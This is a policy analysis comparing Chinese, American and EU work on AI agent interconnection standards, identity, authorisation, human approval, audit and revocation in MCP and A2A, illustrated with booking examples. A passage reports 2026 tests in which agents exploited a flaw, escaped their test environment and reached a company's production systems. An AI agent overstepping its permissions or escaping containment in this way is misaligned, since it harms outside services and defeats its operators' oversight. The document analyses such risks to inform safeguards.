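China's market regulator presented the series, *Artificial Intelligence — Agent Interconnection* (GB/Z 185-2026), on 26 June 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) says the ministry guided the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which organised more than 70 enterprises to draft it. Yicai's report on the regulator's press conference, *中国发布首个智能体互联国家标准体系* (2026), says the 70 include universities and research institutes. More than 100 experts took part, and the drafters took in over 600 public comments.

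Science and Technology Daily's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) gives a lower figure, more than 30 organisations, and names Huawei, Tsinghua University and a software company from the Inspur group. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a drafter, and neither shows who wrote which clause. Inspur told the newspaper that it had turned its own experience into clauses of the standard. Participants normally influence a text this way, though companies also like to make such claims to customers.

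The newspaper's headline refers to eight standards, although the article lists only seven subjects. The ministry, the regulator and the state broadcaster all count seven, so seven is almost certainly right. The parts cover:

1. the overall architecture
2. identity codes
3. identity management, including registration and credentials
4. descriptions of what an agent can do
5. discovery of other agents
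6. interaction between agents
7. calls to outside tools

The prefix GB/Z marks a guidance document, while GB marks a mandatory Chinese national standard and GB/T a recommended one. Zhu Meina, an official at the regulator, said that guidance status would accommodate several technical approaches and leave room for trial and error. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes a unified identity framework for "all AI agents". That coverage is the goal, but the series does not yet require anyone to register an agent. It may do so later, because Zhu also said that the regulator would make the identity-code standard mandatory when the time was right.

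The institute and more than 80 organisations launched a joint initiative on agent protocols at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, and the first pilots won approval that December. The work was nearly finished by 8 May 2026, when the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued the government's main policy on the use and development of agents. The policy backed the work by calling for stronger implementation of key national standards, including those on agent interconnection.

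### Identity codes and the power to revoke them

The architecture has five "domains": users, agents, identity management, interconnection services and access to resources. If the restaurant booking in Shenzhen followed the series, it would go roughly like this:

1. The companies behind the visitor's agent and the restaurant's booking agent each apply to an identity registration provider. The provider verifies the agent, opens an account, assigns a code that belongs to that agent alone and issues credentials.
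2. The restaurant's side registers a description of what its agent can do.
3. The visitor asks for a table, and a discovery service matches the request with the booking agent.
4. The two agents authenticate each other before they exchange anything about the booking. Their credentials help to determine what each may do.
5. They exchange messages one to one, or in a group if a taxi company's agent has to join. The booking agent then looks up free tables by calling the restaurant's database as a tool.

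The IETF's discovery group left ranking out of its charter, but the Chinese series of standards includes "discovery & matching", which could bring a standard much closer to determining which restaurant an agent chooses.

Registration providers issue the identities. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology lists suspension, reactivation and revocation among the operations that follow registration. A provider would presumably carry these out, since it holds the agent's account, but the ministry does not say who may order a revocation or how an agent's owner could appeal.

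That omission could matter a great deal. Agents must authenticate each other before any interaction, so every agent that follows the series should refuse one whose identity a provider has revoked. Revocation would quickly isolate an agent that was emptying people's bank accounts, but it would also let a government cut off a lawful service it disliked, if officials could order it without review. While the series is only guidance, an agent without an identity code can still deal with anyone willing to accept it. If the code became mandatory, the agent would largely lose that option.

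Adoption is at an early stage. CCTV News' *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reported that providers had issued just over 2,000 codes to agents in key industries by July. More than 50 companies were running pilots by June. By comparison, MCP had 10,000 active servers a year after launch, though that figure counts servers rather than agents.

The institute now plans standards for auditing agents and for transactions between agents, according to Lu (2026) in *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*. These standards may affect users more than the first seven parts, because an audit standard could determine what evidence remains after an agent spends someone's money.

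### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

The American programme starts from the assumption that companies should write the protocols. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, launched it on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars:

1. Help industry to develop agent standards, and support American leadership in international standards bodies.
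2. Support open-source protocols that a community develops and maintains.
3. Carry out research on the security and identity of agents.

For the first pillar, NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page.

The centre in charge was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as NIST's recent documents use "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier ones used "AI". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre's job is to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" and to guard against foreign regulation that burdens American technology unnecessarily.

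NIST's stated aim is weak proof of state direction, because its standards work is voluntary and the launch statement leaves protocol design to industry. Western governments would probably have quoted the same aim as proof of state direction if a Chinese ministry had published it for 5G. The aim does make it harder to present the programme to other countries as neutral technical help.

### Who answered NIST's consultations

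NIST held two written consultations. In January 2026, it asked in the Federal Register (2026) for examples of security risks in agent systems and ways to reduce them. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive comments. The respondents included the technology trade association CCIA (2026) and the OpenID Foundation, a standards body (*Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, 2026). Two industry coalitions also replied, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

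Some replies came from outside the industry. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) wrote *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* for a security think tank, and Integrity Institute's *Response to CAISI Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* came from members of a network of people who work on online safety. These few examples cannot establish the balance of the whole consultation, but they do show that an organisation could give its opinion without paying, whereas it would have to pay for a seat on the Agentic AI Foundation's board.

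NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. Respondents also agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

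The second consultation, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), came from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. The centre asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only as long as a task, and how to issue, update and revoke the keys that prove the identity. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference notice *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

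### What NIST has published since

NIST has so far published guidance and analysis but no protocol of its own. Its August 2026 blog post, *Back to the Future*, recommends building on existing identity standards such as OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE. OAuth 2.0, an IETF standard, lets a service give software limited access without the user's password. SPIFFE lets an organisation issue identities to its own software.

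In the restaurant example, the visitor could give the agent a password for a bookings account. The agent could then do anything the visitor could, and the company could not tell from its records which of them had acted. With OAuth, the company could issue a token that allows one booking and expires after ten minutes. NIST wants each agent to have its own identity, tied to the person or system operating it. It concedes that this is harder for consumers than for businesses, because a company has little control over the agents its customers bring.

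The NIST and Chinese approaches differ in who would be able to revoke an agent's identity. A company using SPIFFE issues identities to its own agents and can withdraw them without a national registration provider. This avoids giving one institution power over every agent, but it helps less if the company running a harmful agent will not act. Each service that deals with the agent would then have to block it separately.

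*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series of posts in October. In November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page listed the identity project as soliciting comments, and the centre had not yet decided whether a practical demonstration would be the best next step.

NIST has moved faster on security incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They cover incidents in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that break its operator's controls. Under these practices, developers should be able to shut down such activity, check containment before restarting the agent, and notify the government. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released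 a draft report that defines terms for attacks on agent systems and is open for comment until 18 December.

None of this binds private companies, but voluntary guidance can become binding through contracts. The law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST frameworks often influence procurement rules and what financial supervisors expect. According to NIST, the centre has also agreed to work with the General Services Administration, which buys for government agencies, to support the evaluation of AI in federal procurement. That agreement covers evaluation and does not show that federal buyers already require a particular agent protocol.

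### Harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. It applies to any company that puts such a system into service in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act states the duties in general terms, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail.

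The European Commission asks a recognised European standards body to write a harmonised standard, and experts draft the text. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

Suppose the standard on human oversight specifies how quickly a stop control has to work. A product that meets the specification is presumed to comply with the law, and a regulator who thinks the product unsafe has to show why that presumption should not hold. A company may choose another method, but it then has to demonstrate that the method satisfies the law. Hennessy and Mügge write in *European standardization in flux* that high-risk systems "must comply" with technical standards, which slightly overstates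 the legal requirement. In practice, most companies will probably prefer the method that regulators presume to be good enough. The people who draft the standard therefore have a large say in how much oversight the law requires.

Article 14 contains the main oversight duties. Companies must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
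- stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Other articles require automatic logs and adequate cybersecurity. The Commission's original request to the standards bodies in 2023 covered ten subjects, including human oversight and record-keeping, but not communication between agents.

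An agent can still fall under the Act, because its definition of an AI system includes software that acts with some autonomy. Whether the agent is high-risk depends mainly on its use. An agent that books restaurants would not normally be high-risk, but one that rejects job applicants would be, even if both ran on the same model and used MCP. The recruitment agent's maker would need to let a person override it. The harmonised standard could specify what that person must be able to do, but it would not define the message that carries the instruction from one company's agent to another's. If the protocol has no way to reverse a delegated task, the maker may have to add one or avoid delegating the task.

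The timetable has slipped. The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025, and the Act as passed in 2024 applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay those duties until standards and other support were ready. It set final dates of December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The dates in the 2024 text may therefore no longer be when the duties apply. In an article published in June 2026, Hennessy and Mügge still described the technical standards as "yet to be detailed".

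The Commission has more control over drafting than "delegation" implies. Hennessy and Mügge studied policy documents and public events and conducted ten interviews. They found that the Commission can use legal conditions, funding and persuasion to steer standards bodies, and can withdraw authority from some of them. The Commission admits that it has played an exceptional role in working-group discussions on AI, especially on fundamental rights. Most interviewees spoke off the record, so readers cannot check every claim, but the Commission's admission supports the main one.

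There is a reasonable case for this involvement. A committee of engineers has no special authority to decide how much discrimination is acceptable in a recruitment system, and the Commission at least answers to elected institutions. But Hennessy and Mügge warn that heavy interference could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. If companies see the committees as an arm of the Commission, they may send fewer experts, and the standards could get worse.

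### Will agents split into national blocs?

Several statements point towards a split. The Chinese ministry acknowledges MCP and A2A but says that neither has produced a consensus or fully meets industry's needs. CCTV News reported that the Chinese series already has an English translation, that Russian and Arabic versions will follow, and that its backers plan to promote it in South-East Asia. NIST's centre wants the United States to dominate international standards.

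Some Chinese companies are involved in both Chinese and international standards. Huawei helped to write the Chinese series while also using A2A and taking part in the Agentic AI Foundation and the IETF. State-owned China Telecom was among the first organisations to pilot the Chinese protocols, and it too had an engineer at the IETF's agentproto session.

The government programmes overlap too. The identity standards that NIST recommends include work from the IETF, where Chinese companies are active. Hennessy and Mügge note that the EU's agreements give ISO and IEC priority in developing harmonised standards, and China has become the most active participant in both. Lu quotes a leader of the Chinese drafting institute who wants to help write global rules for agents. That could mean exporting the Chinese series or merging parts of it with other standards, and the institute may not have decided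 which.

Membership in both camps is limited evidence, because a company that joins both may be preparing to build two products. A small booking-software company might support only the protocol its home market requires. A shared protocol doesn't guarantee a shared market either, as Huawei's exclusion from most American networks shows.

Standards are most likely to split over identity. A gateway can often translate between agents that differ only in their tool-call formats, but it cannot make one side accept a credential from an issuer it does not trust.

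Suppose a French visitor's agent, which has no Chinese identity code, tries to book a table at the Shenzhen restaurant. Today the restaurant can choose to accept a foreign credential. If China makes the codes mandatory and recognises only domestic registration providers, the visitor's agent would have to register in China or book through a Chinese agent that has a code. That intermediary would see the booking and might charge for it. American and European services could create the same problem by refusing Chinese credentials.

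Governments can avoid this by recognising each other's issuers. Web browsers already accept security certificates from issuers in many countries, and they can drop an issuer that proves unreliable. China's plan to make the codes mandatory is therefore a better test of the bloc theory than publishing a national series of standards. The plan's most important detail will be whether a restaurant in Shenzhen may accept an identity from a foreign provider.

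## What safety and oversight an agent protocol can carry

Even if the restaurant in Shenzhen accepts a foreign agent's identity, it still doesn't know what the agent is allowed to buy or who is responsible if it makes a mistake. A protocol can carry some of that information. Suppose a customer tells an AI assistant to buy a flight from Madrid to Lisbon for no more than €300. The assistant passes the task over A2A to a travel company's booking agent, which uses MCP to call an airline's reservation tool. The purchase happens two steps away from the assistant.

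The table compares what this purchase needs with what the two protocols provide. The MCP column is based on the revision of 28 July 2026, mainly Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and *Authorization* (2026). The A2A column relies largely on AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). AGNTCY, an open-source project that Cisco has driven, offers its own identity system, so it has an interest in pointing out what A2A lacks.

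| Function | What the purchase needs | MCP | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Proof of who operates each agent | A client ID tied to a web address (SHOULD, where authorisation is in use) | Agent Cards, which operators can sign |
| Responsible owner | A name that outlasts the credentials | Left to others | Left to others |
| Limited authority | Permission for one flight, up to €300 | Authorisation is OPTIONAL; where used, each token MUST be for one server | Access checks on every operation, with limits that each agent sets |
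| Human approval | The customer's consent to this flight at this price | SHOULD | A task can pause to ask, but A2A does not define what the answer permits |
| Record | Who asked, who approved and what happened | Left to applications | Guidance recommends logs and audits |
| Revocation | A way to withdraw permission early | Where authorisation is in use, servers MUST refuse invalid or expired tokens | Not defined |
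| Stopping | A way to halt both agents | Cancellation messages | A CancelTask method |

### Identity and privacy

The assistant has to prove its operator's identity to the booking agent, and the booking agent has to prove its own operator's identity to the airline. Usually the sender signs data with a private key, but the signature has no effect unless the recipient checks it against the sender's public key, which it can look up.

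According to Red Hat (2025), an agent calling another over A2A puts its credentials in the HTTP header of each request, not in the message itself. It obtains those credentials through a process outside the protocol. The other agent's card lists which credentials that agent accepts.

MCP requests carry the name and version of the calling application. In the example that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with the July revision, these are "my-app" and "1.0", which anyone could copy. A client ID metadata document, a file that the assistant's operator publishes at a web address, is much better evidence of who is calling. The airline's login system can fetch it without any earlier dealings with the operator. The document shows who controls the web address, but not whether they are honest.

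A service that an agent breaks into may urgently need to know who operates the agent, because only the operator can shut it down at its source. AGNTCY describes a 2026 cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, escaped their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic found similar behaviour in its own tests. But an agent that breaks in will probably not present its credentials, so identification through a protocol would help mostly by letting services treat unidentified automated traffic with more suspicion.

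If both agents pass on the customer's identity, the customer loses some privacy, because every company in the chain can link the customer's purchases. A permanent code for the assistant would allow much the same linking without a name, because sellers could compare their records. At the IETF's Vienna session on whether to form the agentproto working group, Nicholas Jones suggested that IETF protocols could pass on proof that a request is trustworthy without necessarily passing on who made it. A tool that only compares fares doesn't need the passenger's name, although the airline does.

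A victim of fraud, however, needs to be able to find someone to hold responsible. As a compromise, every service could know who operates the assistant, while only the operator would know who the customer is and would disclose the name under a legal order. The operator would then hold a detailed record of its customers' dealings, which would attract thieves and governments, as lawful interception systems do in mobile networks.

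### Who is responsible after the credentials expire

Suppose the customer discovers three months later that the booking agent bought two tickets. The token that authorised the purchase expired after ten minutes, and the travel company may since have replaced the agent or gone out of business.

The draft charter for agentproto listed auditability among the reasons for giving agents their own identities, but it left identity to other IETF groups. In Vienna, Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that those groups deal with credentials for running software, which do not establish a lasting owner, and that an audit is worth building only if it can identify who was responsible. He asked whether the group would count durable ownership as a gap or assume that somebody else was covering it. The draft minutes record no answer. In the session's chat, Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would cover ownership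 as a way to assign legal liability, and mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested.

The customer needs a dated record of which company was responsible for the booking agent on the day of the purchase. Whoever issues agent identities would have to keep expired entries, and operators would have to report when an agent changed hands. China's identity codes could provide such a record if registration providers keep it long enough. The record wouldn't help the customer if the registered owner were a shell company with no money, and even an accurate entry doesn't establish that the owner owes a refund, which depends on contracts and consumer law.

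### Limited authority

Rosenberg and Jennings distinguish two ways for an agent to get access to another company's service. In the first, the travel company has its own account with the airline, so the airline sees the travel company's credentials and may not know about the customer's €300 limit. In the second, the customer has an account with the airline and grants the agent a token. The airline can then enforce the limit itself if the token includes it.

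MCP began without a common method of authorisation. The overview of the first release by Model Context Protocol (2024) listed tools, data, prompts and cancellation among its features, but not authorisation, though it stated that users must consent to all operations. A contributor later proposed a draft page, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, and the revision of 26 March 2025 included an authorisation page (Model Context Protocol (2025)). Both pages made authorisation OPTIONAL.

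The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) clarified the security guidance and let servers ask the user for information during an interaction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 revision tied a client's credentials to the authorisation server that issued them, and fixed a flaw that could make a client confuse one authorisation server with another. Such mistakes are easy to make because a typical MCP deployment involves much more than one user and one application (Tabata, 2026).

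Authorisation remains OPTIONAL, but a server that uses it MUST check that each token was issued for that server, so a weather tool that receives the assistant's token cannot use it at the airline. If a token lacks a permission, the server can reply with the one it needs, and the client can request a new token. The client is supposed to request its earlier permissions along with the new one so that the customer doesn't lose access halfway through, but this means a token can get broader at every step. A booking agent could start with permission to search and end with permission to book, pay and change passenger details as well.

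Many developers have left out even basic protection. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 (41 per cent) let anyone use their tools without credentials. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reported authentication faults in 380 (92 per cent) of the 414 servers it audited in July. The second figure covers a wider range of faults and a much smaller group of servers, so the two do not show a trend.

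Some unauthenticated servers are harmless, such as one that provides a public train timetable, but the first study also found that others can expose sensitive data. MCP already requires servers to "implement proper access controls", so a server that exposes such data without authentication probably violates the specification.

For every operation, A2A requires agents to check whether the caller may see or change a task, but each agent sets its own limits. A2A messages have no field that names the requested operation. The request is free text, such as "book the cheapest flight to Lisbon", so a security filter between the two agents cannot compare it with a list of permitted operations. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the operation in advance, and the declaration can only narrow what the caller may do. AGNTCY has also sketched a short-lived token tied to one task,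 one action and one service, but does not issue them yet.

Delegation also makes it harder to enforce a total limit. IETF's *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026), an early draft, limits each sub-agent to permissions no broader than those of the whole group. That rule alone would not protect the customer's budget. If the group may spend €300 and two sub-agents may each spend €300, together they can spend €600. The draft also caps how many times the group as a whole may use a resource. Somebody has to count those uses across all the sub-agents, and a spending limit would need the same kind of shared total.

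### Human approval

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification says in its text on tools that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. Its front page uses stronger wording, "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool," but this "must" is in lower case, and the page gives such words their formal meaning only when they are in capitals. The page also says that MCP cannot enforce its consent principles at the protocol level.

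Because approval is only a SHOULD, the maker of the assistant could let customers switch off every confirmation and still claim to follow MCP. If approval were a MUST, the airline could refuse to deal with that product under a contract that required conformance. A developer who already asks for approval would not have to change anything.

Requiring human approval for every tool call would be a bad rule, because a booking agent might run forty searches before it finds a suitable flight. A better rule would require approval only for actions such as spending money or deleting data. Someone then has to decide which tools do those things, and the server's own descriptions are unreliable because a dishonest server could label a payment tool as harmless. MCP therefore requires clients to treat these descriptions as untrusted unless they trust the server.

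The Model Context Protocol does make consent a MUST in at least one case. Some servers act as intermediaries and send users to another company's login page. Under the protocol's *Security Best Practices*, such a server MUST NOT set the cookie that records consent until the user has approved the consent screen. A tester can check the order of those two events. Testing whether a person understood what they approved is much harder, which may be part of why the general rule is only a SHOULD.

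Since July 2026, a tool has also been able to pause in the middle of a call. The airline's tool replies that it needs more input, the assistant's side collects the customer's answer, and the client resends the original call with the answer attached. The database company Supabase wants to use this to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it.

TinyFish's *The Protocol Learned to Stop and Ask* points out that the server's code must avoid doing the work twice, because the approval arrives with a second copy of the call. An airline tool that reserved a seat before asking for approval might reserve another one afterwards. The airline also can't tell from the word "accept" whether the customer or the assistant answered. A signature from the customer's phone, or a check by the customer's bank, would be better evidence.

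A2A handles approval by pausing tasks. The booking agent marks its task as needing authorisation, the assistant does the same with its own task, and the request eventually reaches the customer. Under A2A's working draft, agents MUST NOT treat the pause as permission. They also cannot assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same task, unless the implementation, the issuer or an extension provides for it. Under such an exception, a customer who approves a €280 fare could find that the travel company's system treats the approval as also covering a €15 baggage fee.

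Another early draft, IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), would carry human oversight requirements through the authorisation system. The airline could then see that this purchase needed a person's approval, without relying on the booking agent to report it.

An agent can limit prompt fatigue by asking for permission less often. Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, proposes collecting all the permissions a task needs and asking once. For a trip with a flight, a hotel, insurance, a taxi and a restaurant, one request would replace five. But the customer would give approval before the agent had found the final prices, and the agent would hold all five permissions from the start. An attacker who took control of the agent while it was booking the taxi could also pay for a hotel.

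I would have the agent ask the customer once for permission to search within a budget, and again before making a payment that the customer cannot easily reverse. Someone other than the customer can also give approval. In an example from Rosenberg and Jennings, a bank's agent always asks a human supervisor before it offers a lower loan rate. The supervisor is paid to read these requests, but could also tire of them.

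### CHAP and the record of human decisions

The assistant's operator, the travel company, the airline and the card issuer may each log the purchase, and their logs may disagree. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a copy of A2A's guidance for companies, recommends recording task numbers and auditing significant events. Xiong and colleagues expect real deployments to need fuller audit trails than A2A guarantees. In July 2026, MCP deprecated its Logging feature, which was mainly for diagnostic messages and was never a substitute for an audit.

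The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP) is meant to give these records a common form. According to its designers' October 2026 post for the Agentic AI Foundation, people and agents work in a shared "workspace". Every implementation must support seven methods: one to read the workspace's rules, two to join and leave, three to create, update and complete a task, and one to read the log. A coordinator adds accepted messages to the log in the order they arrive.

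Everything else comes in eleven optional "profiles". The review profile lets a person approve, reject, override, abstain or escalate. An override records the exact change the person made to the agent's work and the reason for it. In the designers' example, a reviewer rewrites the opening of a customer-service reply because it was "Too apologetic for a routine update". If our customer replaced a 6 a.m. flight with one at 10 a.m., the record would show that the customer chose the later and perhaps more expensive flight.

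Because the core is small, developers can test every implementation against all of it. But it contains no method for approving or rejecting anything, so a product could support all of CHAP's core and record no human decisions except the creation of the task. Signatures are also optional. Without them, whoever runs the coordinator could alter the log, so a customer in a dispute with the travel company might have to rely on the company's own version of events. CHAP also records only what participants send to it, so if the booking agent calls the airline directly, outside the workspace, the purchase may not appear in the log.

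### Revocation and stopping

A customer may need to both revoke an agent's permission and stop its work, because an agent with a revoked token can keep running and look for another way to get access, and somebody can restart a stopped agent whose token is still valid.

Revocation works only if it reaches every service that would accept the token. Many services check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the issuer. If a token lasts ten minutes and the customer revokes it after two, such a service may accept it for another eight. Shorter-lived tokens reduce this risk but need renewing more often. IETF's *AAP* (2026), another draft, proposes passing revocation notices between organisations within a fixed time. The agentproto charter calls for agents to have identities separate from their users', so that a service could cut off the agent without locking the customer out of their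 own account.

To stop the purchase, the assistant can use A2A's CancelTask method, which the Agentic AI Foundation lists in version 1.0. The booking agent then has to cancel its own call to the airline. If the assistant itself is malfunctioning, the customer can't rely on it to pass on the instruction and needs another way to stop the purchase, such as asking the bank to block the card. Once the airline has taken the money, stopping the agents doesn't reverse the payment, and the customer has to rely on the airline's refund terms and the law.

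People can also misuse a stop function. An online shop could cut off a rival's shopping agent and call it a security measure. Governments could abuse the power to revoke identities, especially if codes like China's became mandatory. But if only operators can stop their agents, the victims of a careless operator have to wait for that operator to act.

The best protection is probably to match each party's power to stop an agent to its stake in what the agent is doing. A customer should be able to stop their own task, and a service should be able to refuse requests sent to it. A power to disable an agent everywhere needs more safeguards, such as a stated reason, an expiry date and an appeal. A protocol could include fields for the reason and the date, but an appeal requires an institution that can overrule whoever gave the order.

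### The dispute over "AI agent behavioral security"

The IETF draft charter for agentproto explicitly excluded "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing a model from hallucinating (making things up). But it kept user confirmation in scope as a way to limit the harm from hallucinations. If the assistant invented a cheap flight, the group could standardise how the customer confirmed the booking, but not how to stop the model from inventing the flight.

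Altanai Bisht objected to making this a blanket exclusion. Bisht wanted the protocol to carry audit signals that would help applications detect misuse, such as fake calls and synthetic media, but did not expect the IETF to solve deepfakes. Suresh Krishnan, one of the presenters, expected the IETF's OAuth group to handle what an agent may do and how to communicate that policy.

The proponents were right that no message format can make a model truthful, and a group that took on that task might never finish. But Bisht was asking for less. A field that marks a voice as synthetic is ordinary protocol design, although a dishonest sender could leave it blank. The charter was also unclear about what it excluded, because it called for authorisation that accounts for agents' "dynamic behavioral boundaries", meaning permissions that depend on the situation. It could have excluded how a model reaches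 its decisions but not the evidence of what an agent did. That narrower exclusion would probably have met Bisht's objection without adding much work.

### What a protocol can enforce

A protocol can generally carry a rule if the recipient can check that rule from what it receives. The airline's tool can verify that a token is genuine, unexpired, meant for the airline and sufficient for a €280 fare. If any check fails, the tool can refuse the purchase regardless of the agent's message. These limits therefore hold even if the model has made a mistake or an attacker has manipulated it.

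Other safeguards depend on parts of the system that the airline cannot see.

| Question about the purchase | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Is the token valid for this fare? | The protocol, if the airline's tool checks |
| Did the assistant choose a flight that suited the customer? | The model |
| Did the confirmation screen show the full price? | The assistant's operator |
| Did the travel company keep its logs? | The travel company, and any law that requires it to |
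| Who pays for a second ticket bought by mistake? | Contracts and consumer law |

Even the first row depends on the airline's developers. After the July revision of MCP, Maxim Zavodchik of the security company Akamai told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries now depended entirely on how developers implement them. Xiong and colleagues similarly regard MCP as safest in production when the application running the agent has its own explicit controls.

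AGNTCY concludes from the 2026 tests that an agent with a legitimate goal may find an illegitimate way to reach it, and that permissions tied to the agent instead of the task do not prevent this. A token that allows the agent to book only one flight, for up to €300, would limit the damage at every service that checks tokens, but not at the 41 per cent of MCP servers that asked for no credentials.

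## Whether telecommunications is a good guide to AI agents

Early choices in telecommunications lasted because equipment was slow to replace, and they were profitable because companies held patents on them. Agent protocols share only some of these properties. The owner of an MCP server that requires no credentials can fix it with a software update, whereas new phones still supported the GEA-1 cipher years after ETSI banned it. If agent software always changed so easily, it would matter much less who wrote the first version of a protocol.

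### Breaking changes in MCP and A2A

A new generation of mobile network arrives about once a decade, but the July 2026 revision of MCP was the protocol's fifth specification in 20 months, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The revision removed the handshake that had opened every connection. The maintainers froze the text on 21 May and gave developers ten weeks to test it, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that cloud platforms and tool vendors had working versions within days of the release. No mobile operator could replace the equivalent part of its network that quickly.

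Version 1.0 of A2A also broke compatibility with version 0.3. In a talk at AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe, two of A2A's maintainers called the breaking changes unavoidable. Microsoft warned users of its agent software about them, and MuleSoft warned its own users in *Upgrading and Migrating A2A Connector to Version 2.x*. Microsoft and MuleSoft's owner, Salesforce, each have a vote on A2A's steering committee, so both companies were presumably willing to put their own customers through the change.

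The table shows what can happen when an old product is used with a new one that no longer supports the old version. The last row is from Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026).

| Change | Effect on an old product |
|---|---|
| MCP removed the opening handshake | The server refuses the connection |
| MCP changed the error code for a missing resource | The product may not recognise the error |
| A2A renamed "message/send" as "SendMessage" | The other agent does not recognise the request |
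| A2A removed the label that gave an object's type | The product cannot tell what it has received |

According to *Migrate to the MCP 2026-07-28 Spec* (Tiwari, 2026), a guide from a company that sells MCP testing tools, the refused connections were the main problem with MCP's revision. Four months after the release, many clients still used the old version, including internal tools that nobody had changed and desktop apps whose users never install updates. A new client can fall back to the handshake when it connects to an old server, but an old client can't switch to the new version. The owner of a public server therefore has to support both versions or turn some customers away.

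Supporting both takes little work, because the official TypeScript development kit does it by default. But it creates a security risk. One of July's fixes requires the client to check which authorisation server has answered it. An old client may not make that check, even if the server is up to date, just as a better 5G cipher does not protect a phone that has fallen back to 2G.

### Why early choices may still last

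MCP's maintainers have decided to make such breaks rare. Before July they had no formal policy on removing features and could make breaking changes without warning, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out. They now promise at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, or 90 days if it is an active security risk, according to Real Python (2026). In November they moved to two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

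Developers had good reason to want this, but it makes the existing design harder to change. Under the new policy, a capability can start as an optional extension and may never enter the main specification. A proposal for MCP to record who approved a payment would probably start as an extension, which no product would have to support.

Changing a single word could be even harder. If MCP's maintainers replaced the SHOULD on human approval with a MUST, no message would change, and old and new software would still connect. But every product that lets customers switch off all confirmations would stop conforming, and its maker would have to remove that option and annoy those customers, or stop claiming to follow MCP. Fast software updates do not reduce this kind of lock-in, because the obstacle is commercial.

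The number of installed servers adds to it. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, counted 9,652 servers and 28,959 records of individual versions in MCP's official registry in May 2026. The average of three versions per server suggests that many owners update their servers, although a few frequently updated projects could account for most of the versions.

Credentials are harder to move than code. MCP now ties a client's credentials to the authorisation server that issued them, so if an airline switches authorisation servers, every client has to register again. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, a separate extension lets an employer use its identity provider to control centrally which MCP servers its staff can reach. A company that has set up hundreds of permissions this way would need a strong reason to rebuild them around another protocol.

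### Can models translate between protocols?

AI models might make the choice of protocol less important by translating between protocols. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes Agora, a "meta-protocol" that lets agents adopt whichever protocol suits the interaction. A hotel's agent could read A2A's documentation and work out that "message/send" and "SendMessage" mean the same thing, whereas GSM-era phones and masts could not learn a protocol by reading its documentation.

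The same survey warns that agents built on language models lose the predictability of older formal languages. If a model translated each message correctly 99 per cent of the time, a purchase that took 20 messages would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one mistake. Developers can largely avoid this by having the model write a converter once and then testing it.

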